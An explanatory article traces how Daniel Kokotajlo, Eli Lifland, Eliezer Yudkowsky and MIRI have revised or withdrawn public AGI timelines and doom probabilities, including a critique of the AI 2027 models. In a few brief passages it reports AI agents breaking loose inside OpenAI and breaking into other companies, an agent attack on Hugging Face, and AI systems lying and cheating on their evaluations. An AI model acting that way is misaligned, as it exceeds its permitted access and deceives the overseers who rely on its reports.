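# How leaders of small AI organizations have revised or retracted their public risk estimates

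## What a public AI risk estimate says and what counts as revising it

A public AI risk estimate is a date or probability that a person or group gives for a future event in artificial intelligence (AI). A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named level of ability, and a p(doom) is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Forecasters revise both kinds of estimate, and sometimes reverse direction within a year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. Over the next nine months its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as able as people across most mental work) from 2028 to December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A median date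 is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. His co-author Eli Lifland also moved his date later. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

Several newspapers reported the later dates but misstated the size of the change because they compared different kinds of numbers. Avoiding that mistake requires knowing what an estimate contains.

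### The parts of an estimate

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies were starting to train AI to do all of AI research. He said of when they would succeed, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028." The remark, which he later posted in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo 2026), has an event (companies automate AI research), a deadline (the end of 2028), a summary statistic (the 50% point, so a median) and an owner (Kokotajlo himself, as distinct from his team), but no condition. Six weeks earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which rules out a government slowdown. Kokotajlo did not mention this assumption in his five-minute talk, although his audience had some power to bring about a slowdown.

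AGI is probably the event name that causes the most confusion. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, plots Kokotajlo's "AGI medians" since 2018 as a single line, but the points are based on statements about different events. The early points are based on the probability Kokotajlo gave to machines matching human intelligence by 2040. The point for November 2020 comes from a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would arrive by 2030. A later point is a date for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median on the graph drops from 2050 to 2030 within 2020, and an unknown part of that drop comes from switching events. The AI Futures Project prints the original wording beside most of the dates, so readers can see the switch.

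The group has since used narrower terms. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and is what the group now means by AGI. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, while he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Two accurate reports of his views at that time could therefore give dates about a year apart if they used different milestones.

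In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things people may be counting down to when they talk about timelines: an AI system with particular capabilities, an effect in the physical world, the point of no return, the moment AI takes over AI research, a visible AI takeover, and the death of everyone.

Probabilities of catastrophe have the same problem. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not people die. Extinction means that everybody dies, and it could happen without a takeover, for instance in a war fought with weapons that AI helped to design. "Doom" can mean either of these or something milder. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. It then lists some well-known figures: 99.99%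 from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The list gives no deadline or condition for any figure and describes the outcome only for Amodei's ("catastrophic"), so readers can't tell whether Musk and Hinton agree or disagree widely. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former AI insiders gave the New York City Council that warning in October 2026. They were talking about something close to takeover, and a person could share their view and still put the probability of extinction at 15%.

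A deadline given as a number of years from now moves later when someone repeats it in the same words. *AI 2027* opens by noting that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In April 2025, "within five years" meant by April 2030. Anyone who repeats the phrase in April 2027 has pushed the forecast back two years, to April 2032.

A conditional estimate holds only if a stated assumption is true, and an unconditional one averages over the ways things might go. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if nobody slows AI development and at 10% if governments do, and thinks a slowdown as likely as not. The unconditional estimate is

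0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.

Now treaty talks collapse, and the forecaster cuts the chance of a slowdown to 20%. The unconditional estimate rises to

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%,

although the forecaster's opinion of the technology is what it was before. The conditional figure stays at 40% throughout. It follows that a speaker who says 25% one year and 40% the next may have become more worried, or may just have started assuming that no slowdown will come.

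The owner of a number is easy to get wrong too, since people who work together often disagree. The August 2026 update gave these dates for the arrival of AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

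All three forecasters enter different assumptions into the same mathematical model, then adjust its output to produce what they call an all-things-considered forecast. The adjustments can be large. In April 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly stronger than AC, while Lifland's own median was 2030 because Lifland expected the model to have undiscovered flaws. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland writes that the later date now looks closer to the truth. "The AI Futures Project predicts" could therefore refer to a forecast from any of the three or from the model. After the group launched a new model in late 2025, several newspapers attributed the default dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, though they came from Lifland's settings.

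### Mode and median

The modal year is the single most likely year, and it can fall well before the median, the point by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027. The cumulative chance is 47% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030, around the middle of May if the 8% is spread evenly across the year. "Most likely 2027" and "as likely as not by mid-2030" therefore describe the same belief. AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive many decades from now.

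Readers can mistake the gap between a forecaster's most likely (modal) year and median year for a revision. A reporter who prints the first as 2027 and, a year later, the second as 2030 will think the forecaster has moved back by three years. Something close to this happened to *AI 2027*. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland recalled on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the writing started. By publication that median had moved to 2028, but the scenario kept 2027.

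The AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with dates from the new model. Kokotajlo's own median had moved later by between two and three years, but the articles measured the change from the wrong starting point. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not shown its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The Independent also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which a careful reader could have used to correct the comparison.

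The new model's headline dates added another complication because they were calculated by setting every input to its median value. When a model has several uncertain inputs, this result can differ from the median of the dates it produces over thousands of random draws of those inputs. The AI Futures Project says the gap is sometimes significant. A reader tracking a change over time therefore has to compare the same statistic in the earlier and later estimates.

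### What counts as a revision

A forecaster has changed a belief if the number changes while the event, deadline, condition, statistic and owner of the estimate stay the same. If any of those also changes, readers have to convert the two numbers to common terms before comparing them, and often the forecaster has not published enough to make that possible.

The August 2026 update is hard to classify because it reported slightly shorter timelines while also changing what its dates assumed. In an appendix, the forecasters explained that they had never been clear on whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The supporting documents implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't. All forecasts from then on would assume the fastest technically feasible progress. That change alone would bring the date forward for any forecaster who had been allowing for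 slowdowns. The update at least disclosed the change, but it is unclear how much of the small shift came from it.

Once a real change of estimate is on the table, what matters is how the author handled it. There are five possible outcomes:

- Acknowledged with reasons. The author names the old estimate, says that it has changed and explains why. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's AC median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and listed the causes, among them faster growth in the length of coding task that AI can complete.
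- Acknowledged without reasons. The author admits the change and leaves it there. Lifland comes close to this on a move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024: "I forget why I updated", he wrote in the January 2026 history, adding a guess that time spent around people with shorter timelines had something to do with it.
- Unacknowledged. The new estimate conflicts with the old one, and a search turns up no mention of the change by the author.
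- Withdrawn. The author takes the number back, or stops being willing to give one, and offers no replacement.
- Unchanged. The author repeats the old estimate or says that it still stands. Silence does not qualify, since a person who spoke once and never returned to the subject may have changed their mind in private.

"Unacknowledged" means only that no acknowledgement has been found. One may still exist, because forecasters also talk on podcasts, at private workshops and in replies on social media, where an explanation is easy to miss. The labels also don't show whether a revision was a reasonable response to the evidence. That needs separate tests, because how fully a forecaster explains a revision doesn't determine how sensible it was.

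### Small organizations and their audience

A small organization here means an independent group or start-up with a handful to a few hundred staff. A company that has since grown far larger also counts if it was that size when its leader gave the estimate, and the leader's later statements are then relevant as revisions. The AI Futures Project is near the bottom of the range. Kokotajlo described it to the senators as "a small research nonprofit", and its 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 had six authors.

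Groups this small get more attention from policymakers than their size would suggest. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists the heads of two other small groups that test AI models, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, as witnesses for the September hearing. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Sanders had arranged a private briefing earlier that month for senators of both parties. The speakers were Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

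Part of the explanation is Kokotajlo's track record. In 2021 he published a forecast of the years to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that it could almost pass for a slightly garbled history of the period. OpenAI hired him a year later. The New York Times covered his public break with the company in 2024, and he told the senators that he had left partly to speak more freely. At the New York hearing, Gioino reported, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk is. Lawmakers and reporters who want a figure therefore have to ask someone else, and "50% by the end of 2028" is short enough to repeat.

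A public estimate also goes out of date quickly. On 10 November 2026, forty-one days after the Senate hearing, Kokotajlo and five colleagues announced that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

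## Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI: from early dates for superintelligence to declining to give one

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been writing about when machines will overtake human intelligence since 1996, when he was seventeen. No other leader of a small AI group has a longer public record. In 2000 he co-founded a nonprofit to build such a machine. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of Berkeley, California, which now campaigns to stop anyone from building one. When the nonprofit was founded, Yudkowsky freely gave dates for superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at every kind of mental work) and expected a good outcome. He now expects superintelligence to kill everyone and avoids saying when.

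### Dates from 1996 to 2001

Yudkowsky used the word "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than our own. Yudkowsky (1996) announced his first essay on the subject in a mailing list post, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, and summed up its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He did not give a date for the Singularity in the post.

By 1999 Yudkowsky was giving dates, including one for the arrival of molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom: "My own guess would be no later than 2010". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reprinted the passage in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022), a critique of Yudkowsky's forecasting. Yudkowsky thought that people were virtually certain to misuse nanotechnology on purpose and that it could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence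 to come first. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) reported that he had once predicted nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. In the original passage, he gave 2010 as the latest date for nanotechnology's arrival and attached no year to the destruction.

Yudkowsky's dates for AI mixed forecasts with ambitions. In a 1999 reply headed *Singularity?*, he wrote that AI researchers would take until 2020 "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005. That October, in *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky 1999), he posted a "hoped-for timeline" in which little happens until July 2007, when his institute borrows the world's spare computing power to test an AI. On 1 January 2000 he released *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000), a long strategy document, and announced that "the target date is 2010", assuming work started soon. In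 the document he called 2005 preferable and wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it". He made the same distinction in a 2001 version of *Staring into the Singularity*, where he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting the 2005 date if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year.

A missed target is weak evidence of a person's skill at forecasting. Yudkowsky never received a hundred million dollars a year, and in early 2001 he still listed tax-exempt status, a workable design, funding and engineers as future steps.

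Some of the statements, though, were plainly forecasts. In early 2001 a correspondent remarked that the date of the Singularity seemed to have moved from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. In a reply headed *What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky warned against counting on 2008, because his range still extended to 2020. He added that 2025 was now "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that the correspondent could rely on that date. In another 2001 text, which Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky expected his own team's AI to surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

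He later explained that he had set that range by taking his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it. The whole range has now passed.

### What he retracted

The first retraction concerned what a superintelligence would want. In a December 2004 message, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He described this mistake at length in essays from 2008, later collected as "Coming of Age". As a teenager he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, so its goals would not need careful design.

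Yudkowsky's second retraction covered everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, including the early dates. He told readers to treat that work as written by "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose opinions he did not share. When Garfinkel looked through the later essays again, he found an account of why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about AI, but no examination of why the forecasts had failed. Yudkowsky thus gave reasons for abandoning his belief in benevolence, but withdrew the dates mostly through this general disclaimer.

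MIRI (2025) is less candid about the change in the short history in its fundraising appeal, which describes its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on building superintelligence without catastrophic outcomes. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, says that Yudkowsky's goal at MIRI's founding was to build a superintelligence, and that the concern with its dangers came later.

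Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger rose when he stopped believing that a superintelligence would be benevolent by default, because an early arrival date then implied more danger instead of less. Under the old belief, the risk was that nanotechnology would arrive first, so faster AI research made everyone safer. If that belief is wrong, someone has to learn how to give a superintelligence acceptable goals before anyone switches it on, and faster research leaves less time for that. The power that would have let it rescue humanity from nanotechnology would also let it kill everyone. This change of belief could therefore make a person far more frightened even if their predicted dates stayed the same.

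His estimate of the chance of doom then kept rising. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky recalls putting it at around 50% in the early 2010s. By 2022 he was publicly treating doom as close to certain. His statements on timing became vaguer. In 2006, in a thread titled *Anti-singularity spam*, a correspondent described him as very sceptical of predictions about the future, and Yudkowsky (2006) replied that popular futurism was in too bad a state for him to fix. On his website he now says only that technology will exceed human intelligence "very shortly – on a historical scale".

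### The bet with Bryan Caplan

One dated commitment remains from the years after the retraction, a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human goals has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the full terms, published in Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if a particular person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

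A reader might take the bet as a sign that Yudkowsky thought the world more likely than not to end by 2030. The terms do not support that. Let *r* be the real interest rate and *p* the chance that AI ends the world in time. Yudkowsky gets $100 now and repays $200 thirteen years later with probability 1 − *p*, so he comes out ahead if

*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

At a real interest rate of zero, Yudkowsky needs *p* to be above 50%. At 2% he needs about 35%, and at 5.5% *p* can be zero, since the deal is then an ordinary loan at a fair rate. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

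Yudkowsky cautioned against reading the bet as a forecast on the day it appeared. In a comment under Caplan's post, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive. He wrote that the bet was not necessarily "a strong epistemic stance". But he said readers could infer something from the year he had chosen, because survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. One of the bets he lost was against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol, so he has not always erred by expecting AI too early.

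Another commenter, writing as "entirelyuseless", described a bet from 2008 that is closer to Yudkowsky's present position. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky would owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligence without human goals and the world survived. The bet has no deadline. Leaving interest aside, taking Yudkowsky's side makes sense only for someone who gives that combination less than a 1% chance.

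Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* later reported a second taker, Greg Colburn, who received $250 on the same terms and will owe $500 in 2030. Colburn's acceptance shows that a pessimist can put a deadline on the claim, but it is not evidence of Yudkowsky's view.

### Certainty about the outcome

Yudkowsky published the post known as "Death with Dignity" on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of giving AI safe goals, and that people could at best improve the odds a little and so die with more dignity. As an example of useful work, he imagined a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". He gave no year for the prediction. Because he rounded the chance of survival to zero, his estimate could rise or fall substantially without readers seeing a different number.

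In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's main public statement of its position, the staff wrote that they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human "in the next year or two", and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. They stated the danger much more firmly, writing that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

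The phrase about the next year or two refers to later dates as time passes, as described earlier for "within five years". MIRI put the text on its website in February 2025, and Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) reposted it on the forum LessWrong that August with the sentence unchanged. MIRI last edited its own page in December 2025 and left the sentence in. Over those ten months, the end of the period that MIRI would not rule out moved from early 2027 to late 2027, and the far end moved from 2045 towards 2046. MIRI may have intended this, or may not have revisited the wording.

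Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title is a conditional estimate with a probability close to 100%. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* restates it as a claim that life on Earth will end if the large AI companies succeed in what they are trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares do not commit to a date for that success in the book.

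A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed what had happened since. By March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. In May AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and by July they were breaking into other companies. These events support one of the book's premises, that AI systems will pursue goals their makers never intended. They are poor evidence on timing, because Yudkowsky and his coauthors had named no year by which to judge them early or late.

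### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

"Death with Dignity" prompted Garfinkel to write his critique. He thought the post would have had far less effect if someone else had written it, since it contained few substantial arguments, and he concluded that readers were accepting its claims on trust. He wanted to know whether Yudkowsky's forecasting record justified that trust.

Two of Garfinkel's examples are failed predictions by Yudkowsky that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and that his own team would build AI by about the same year. Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky was only around twenty when he made the first. He counted it anyway because, like Yudkowsky's present claim, it predicted near-term doom from a new technology with a confidence few others shared.

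A third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a small team using a few deep insights to write a program that could improve itself and leap ahead of the world from "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and accumulated content. Garfinkel judged that the following decade had fit Hanson's view better, since progress had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. He also argued that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, had relied too heavily on a theorem about rational choice to predict how AI would behave, and had never publicly taken the misses into account.

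Garfinkel concluded only that readers should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject for a long time. He acknowledged that he had picked bad predictions and that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Garfinkel also had a stake in the disagreement, since he put his own estimate of existential risk from AI this century in the low to middle single digits.

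Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that a mixed record is the price of working on new questions. People without embarrassing predictions have mostly made no large claims at all. In Ngo's view an outsider should defer to Yudkowsky mainly on which ideas to take seriously, and there his record is outstanding, because many of the field's researchers have since adopted ideas that he put forward first. Ngo proposed correcting for overconfidence and then still giving the corrected view a good deal of weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and Ngo gives them 10%. Halve Yudkowsky's figure, give it a weight of 30%, and the result is

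0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

That is about double Ngo's own figure, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes whether a grant in such an uncertain field is worth making.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that the exact numbers can matter enormously. He took Yudkowsky's p(doom) to be something like 99.99%. If that is right, AI kills everyone in all but one of ten thousand futures, and preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference only in that one. Shah's own figure was less than 50%, which means the same work matters in more than half of futures. A donor who switched from Yudkowsky's estimate to Shah's would therefore value it thousands of times more.

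Other commenters defended the 2008 debate, pointing out that Hanson's forecasts also had flaws and that many researchers still expected sudden progress. Garfinkel partly conceded, later writing that a second version would either drop the general claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

However, the critic and his main opponent, Ngo, mostly agreed about the probabilities. Ngo defended Yudkowsky's ideas, but agreed that Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident and that nobody should adopt his literal figures. A reader can learn a lot from Yudkowsky's record about whether AI risk deserves attention, but it gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 99% to one of 50%.

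The argument started again when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Asterisk's reviewer complained that Yudkowsky and his co-author were "persistently unable to update their priors". Aaronson, a computer scientist, thought readers should update instead. He noted that AI systems had begun lying to people in pursuit of goals and cheating on their own evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned decades earlier, while companies raced each other and dropped their safety commitments. The reviewer and Aaronson can both be right, because Yudkowsky's descriptions of how AI would misbehave have held up much better than his early dates. Neither record settles how likely extinction is.

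### Error or scoring

Leaving out the date can be honest, because a person can be confident of how a process ends without knowing how long it will take. Soares compares his position to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure he will lose but unsure which piece will deliver checkmate. In a 2021 essay on AGI timelines, Yudkowsky called naming particular years mentally harmful, although he admitted that his behaviour pointed to a median well before 2050. He had once given a fifteen-year range and missed all of it, so this is a reasonable lesson to draw, and it prevents one kind of error, another false date like 2010.

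A forecaster who is uncertain about a date can still publish a range wide enough to avoid false precision. Lifland's range for the Automated Coder spans more than forty years. MIRI expresses similar uncertainty without numbers. One reader may take "uncomfortable ruling out" to mean a 3% chance and another 30%, and if nothing has happened two years later, neither can tell whether MIRI was wrong. Yudkowsky has published few forecasts in the past decade that can be scored, with occasional exceptions such as those on the mathematics olympiad that he exchanged with Paul Christiano in 2021.

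The book's conditional claim is also hard to test, because somebody would have to build a superintelligence. If humanity survived, the claim would be wrong and the commenter from 2008 could collect $1,000, but if the claim were right, nobody would be left to record it. The claim will remain untested if governments prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, as the authors want.

Yudkowsky may also have missed out on credit by declining to give a date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored published forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that forecasters, the public and most AI experts had expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. Todd could mark his own March 2025 forecasts as too slow because he had written numbers down. If MIRI had written down numbers that spring and expected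 rapid progress, it might now have a good result to set against 2001.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) suggested that people who will not give dates could instead agree in advance to reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in June 2025. Valentine worried that warnings can grow more urgent for years while the predicted event always seems imminent. The proposal is loose, since Valentine could not define "basically like it does today", and the agents that broke into other companies in 2026 have probably made the condition hard to meet. It would still have committed people to a check before they knew the result.

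In October 2026 Soares went further than MIRI had. On a podcast, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked whether he gave a better than even chance that humans would be gone in ten years. Soares replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. If the chance of extinction given superintelligence is 95%, his answer implies at least a 53% chance that somebody builds one early enough to cause extinction by late 2036. Soares was speaking for himself, and "at this point" suggests that his estimate may once have been lower. He gave no earlier figure in *The Problem* or the book, so a reader cannot tell how far it has moved.

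## Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland up to January 2026: how the AI 2027 authors moved their dates later

Unlike Yudkowsky, who stopped giving dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave them often enough to trace most of the changes. The January 2026 history by the AI Futures Project tracks both men's median dates for AGI. Between 2018 and the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by about forty-three years. By January 2026, it had moved later by about three and a half years. Lifland's moved from 2060 to 2031 and then to 2035. They say their dates moved later in 2025 more because of faults they found in their modelling than because of any news about AI.

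### Two records of changing medians

Kokotajlo's record runs as follows, leaving out statements that repeated an earlier date:

| When | Median for AGI | Reason given, and cautions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | No reason recorded; reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | No reason recorded; reconstructed from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No reason recorded; the event was "the point of no return" |
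| August 2021 | 2029 | No reason recorded; Kokotajlo recalled the figure later |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No reason stated; the history mentions his move to OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Timeline modelling by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research |
| November 2025 | about 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
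| January 2026 | December 2030 | The group's new model |

The evidence is weakest for Kokotajlo's largest changes. Lifland, who compiled the history, converted the two early probabilities into medians of "maybe" 2070 and 2050, so a rise of ten percentage points appears on the graph as a shift of twenty years. The drop to 2027 is better supported, but its cause is unclear. For December 2022, Lifland quotes only a statement that Kokotajlo's timelines had "shortened somewhat". The 2027 date comes from a remark in February 2025 that his median had been 2027 since 2022. Lifland links the drop to Kokotajlo joining OpenAI in late 2022, but in the previous entry he quotes Kokotajlo as having joined early that year and found that things went "mostly as I expected".

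From 2025, Kokotajlo gave reasons when he changed his dates. In February he credited the change to Lifland and Jurkovic's argument, then added that he was probably open to it because of the "pretraining slowdown", the smaller gains companies were getting from training ever larger models.

Lifland's record has more reasons in it, including two that he has partly forgotten:

| When | Median for AGI | Reason given, and cautions |
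|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Roughly shared Holden Karnofsky's forecast; the event was "transformative AI" |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Not exactly remembered; probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Not remembered; partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the timeline model; high scores on a research benchmark |
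| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished models' dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |

In the last step, Lifland may have made his date more precise rather than changed it. The history treats a bare year as the middle of that year, so "2035" followed by "January 2035" looks like a move of six months.

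In January 2024, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were eleven years apart. By April 2025 the gap was three years, because the same modelling had moved Kokotajlo's later and Lifland's earlier. This is some evidence that they didn't build the models to justify a date they already agreed on. It is weaker than it looks, because Lifland suspects that the people around him had influenced his estimate in mid-2024, before he had a model.

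### How the AI 2027 models produced a date

The year 2027 started as Kokotajlo's intuition. Lifland told AXRP that when the group began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks that require planning and catching one's own mistakes. Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. On every benchmark he could find, extending the trend also put AI at the top score by the end of 2027. The numerical timeline models came later, and Lifland described them as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning.

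Both models forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler one, called "time horizon extension", used measurements by METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In early 2025 the horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes. From there the forecasters worked in five steps:

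1. They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.
2. They gave a 45% chance that this pace would hold (exponential growth), 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and 10% that doublings would slow down.
3. They chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic a month and a half.
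4. They added some months for the AI to become fast and cheap.
5. They shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

They then ran the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, which gave a spread of dates instead of one.

The second step matters a great deal. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then *n* doublings take

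*T* × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) / *a*.

At 2,000 working hours to a year, Lifland's ten-year threshold is about 16 doublings away from 15 minutes. Those doublings take 72 months at a steady 4.5 months each, but only about 37 if each takes 10% less time than the one before. The choice of curve alone therefore moves the date by almost three years, before any allowance for AI helping with research. The shrinking doublings can never take more than *T*/*a*, or 45 months, in total, however many a forecaster requires.

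The other model, "benchmarks and gaps", started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It estimated when AI would match the best humans on those tasks, then added time for each gap between doing well on a benchmark and doing the real work of an AI company. With Lifland's inputs, the time horizon extension model gave a median of August 2027 and the benchmarks and gaps model gave December 2028. Both were earlier than his own median of 2030.

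### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the models came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the code as well as the write-up and objected first to the superexponential curve. Each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, and all the doublings together take a fixed amount of time, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon on the same date whatever horizon it starts from. A Reddit user had tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035 for a superhuman coder, with the distribution peaking in mid-2026.

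It was also impossible to tell from the data which curve to use. When titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's eleven data points, they fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

Some other complaints were about differences between the models and how they were presented. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had set by hand. A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed time horizons rising steeply, but neither model had produced that curve. The authors later plotted new AI systems on the graph and said the results fit their prediction. Lifland told titotal that the curve was "meant to give a rough sense" of the forecast.

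The group answered at length in December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It accepted one error with a large effect, in the step that allows for AI speeding up research. The model took AI to be making research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025, and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. To get the speed halfway between those points, the code took the geometric mean of the two figures:

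√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, the part above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

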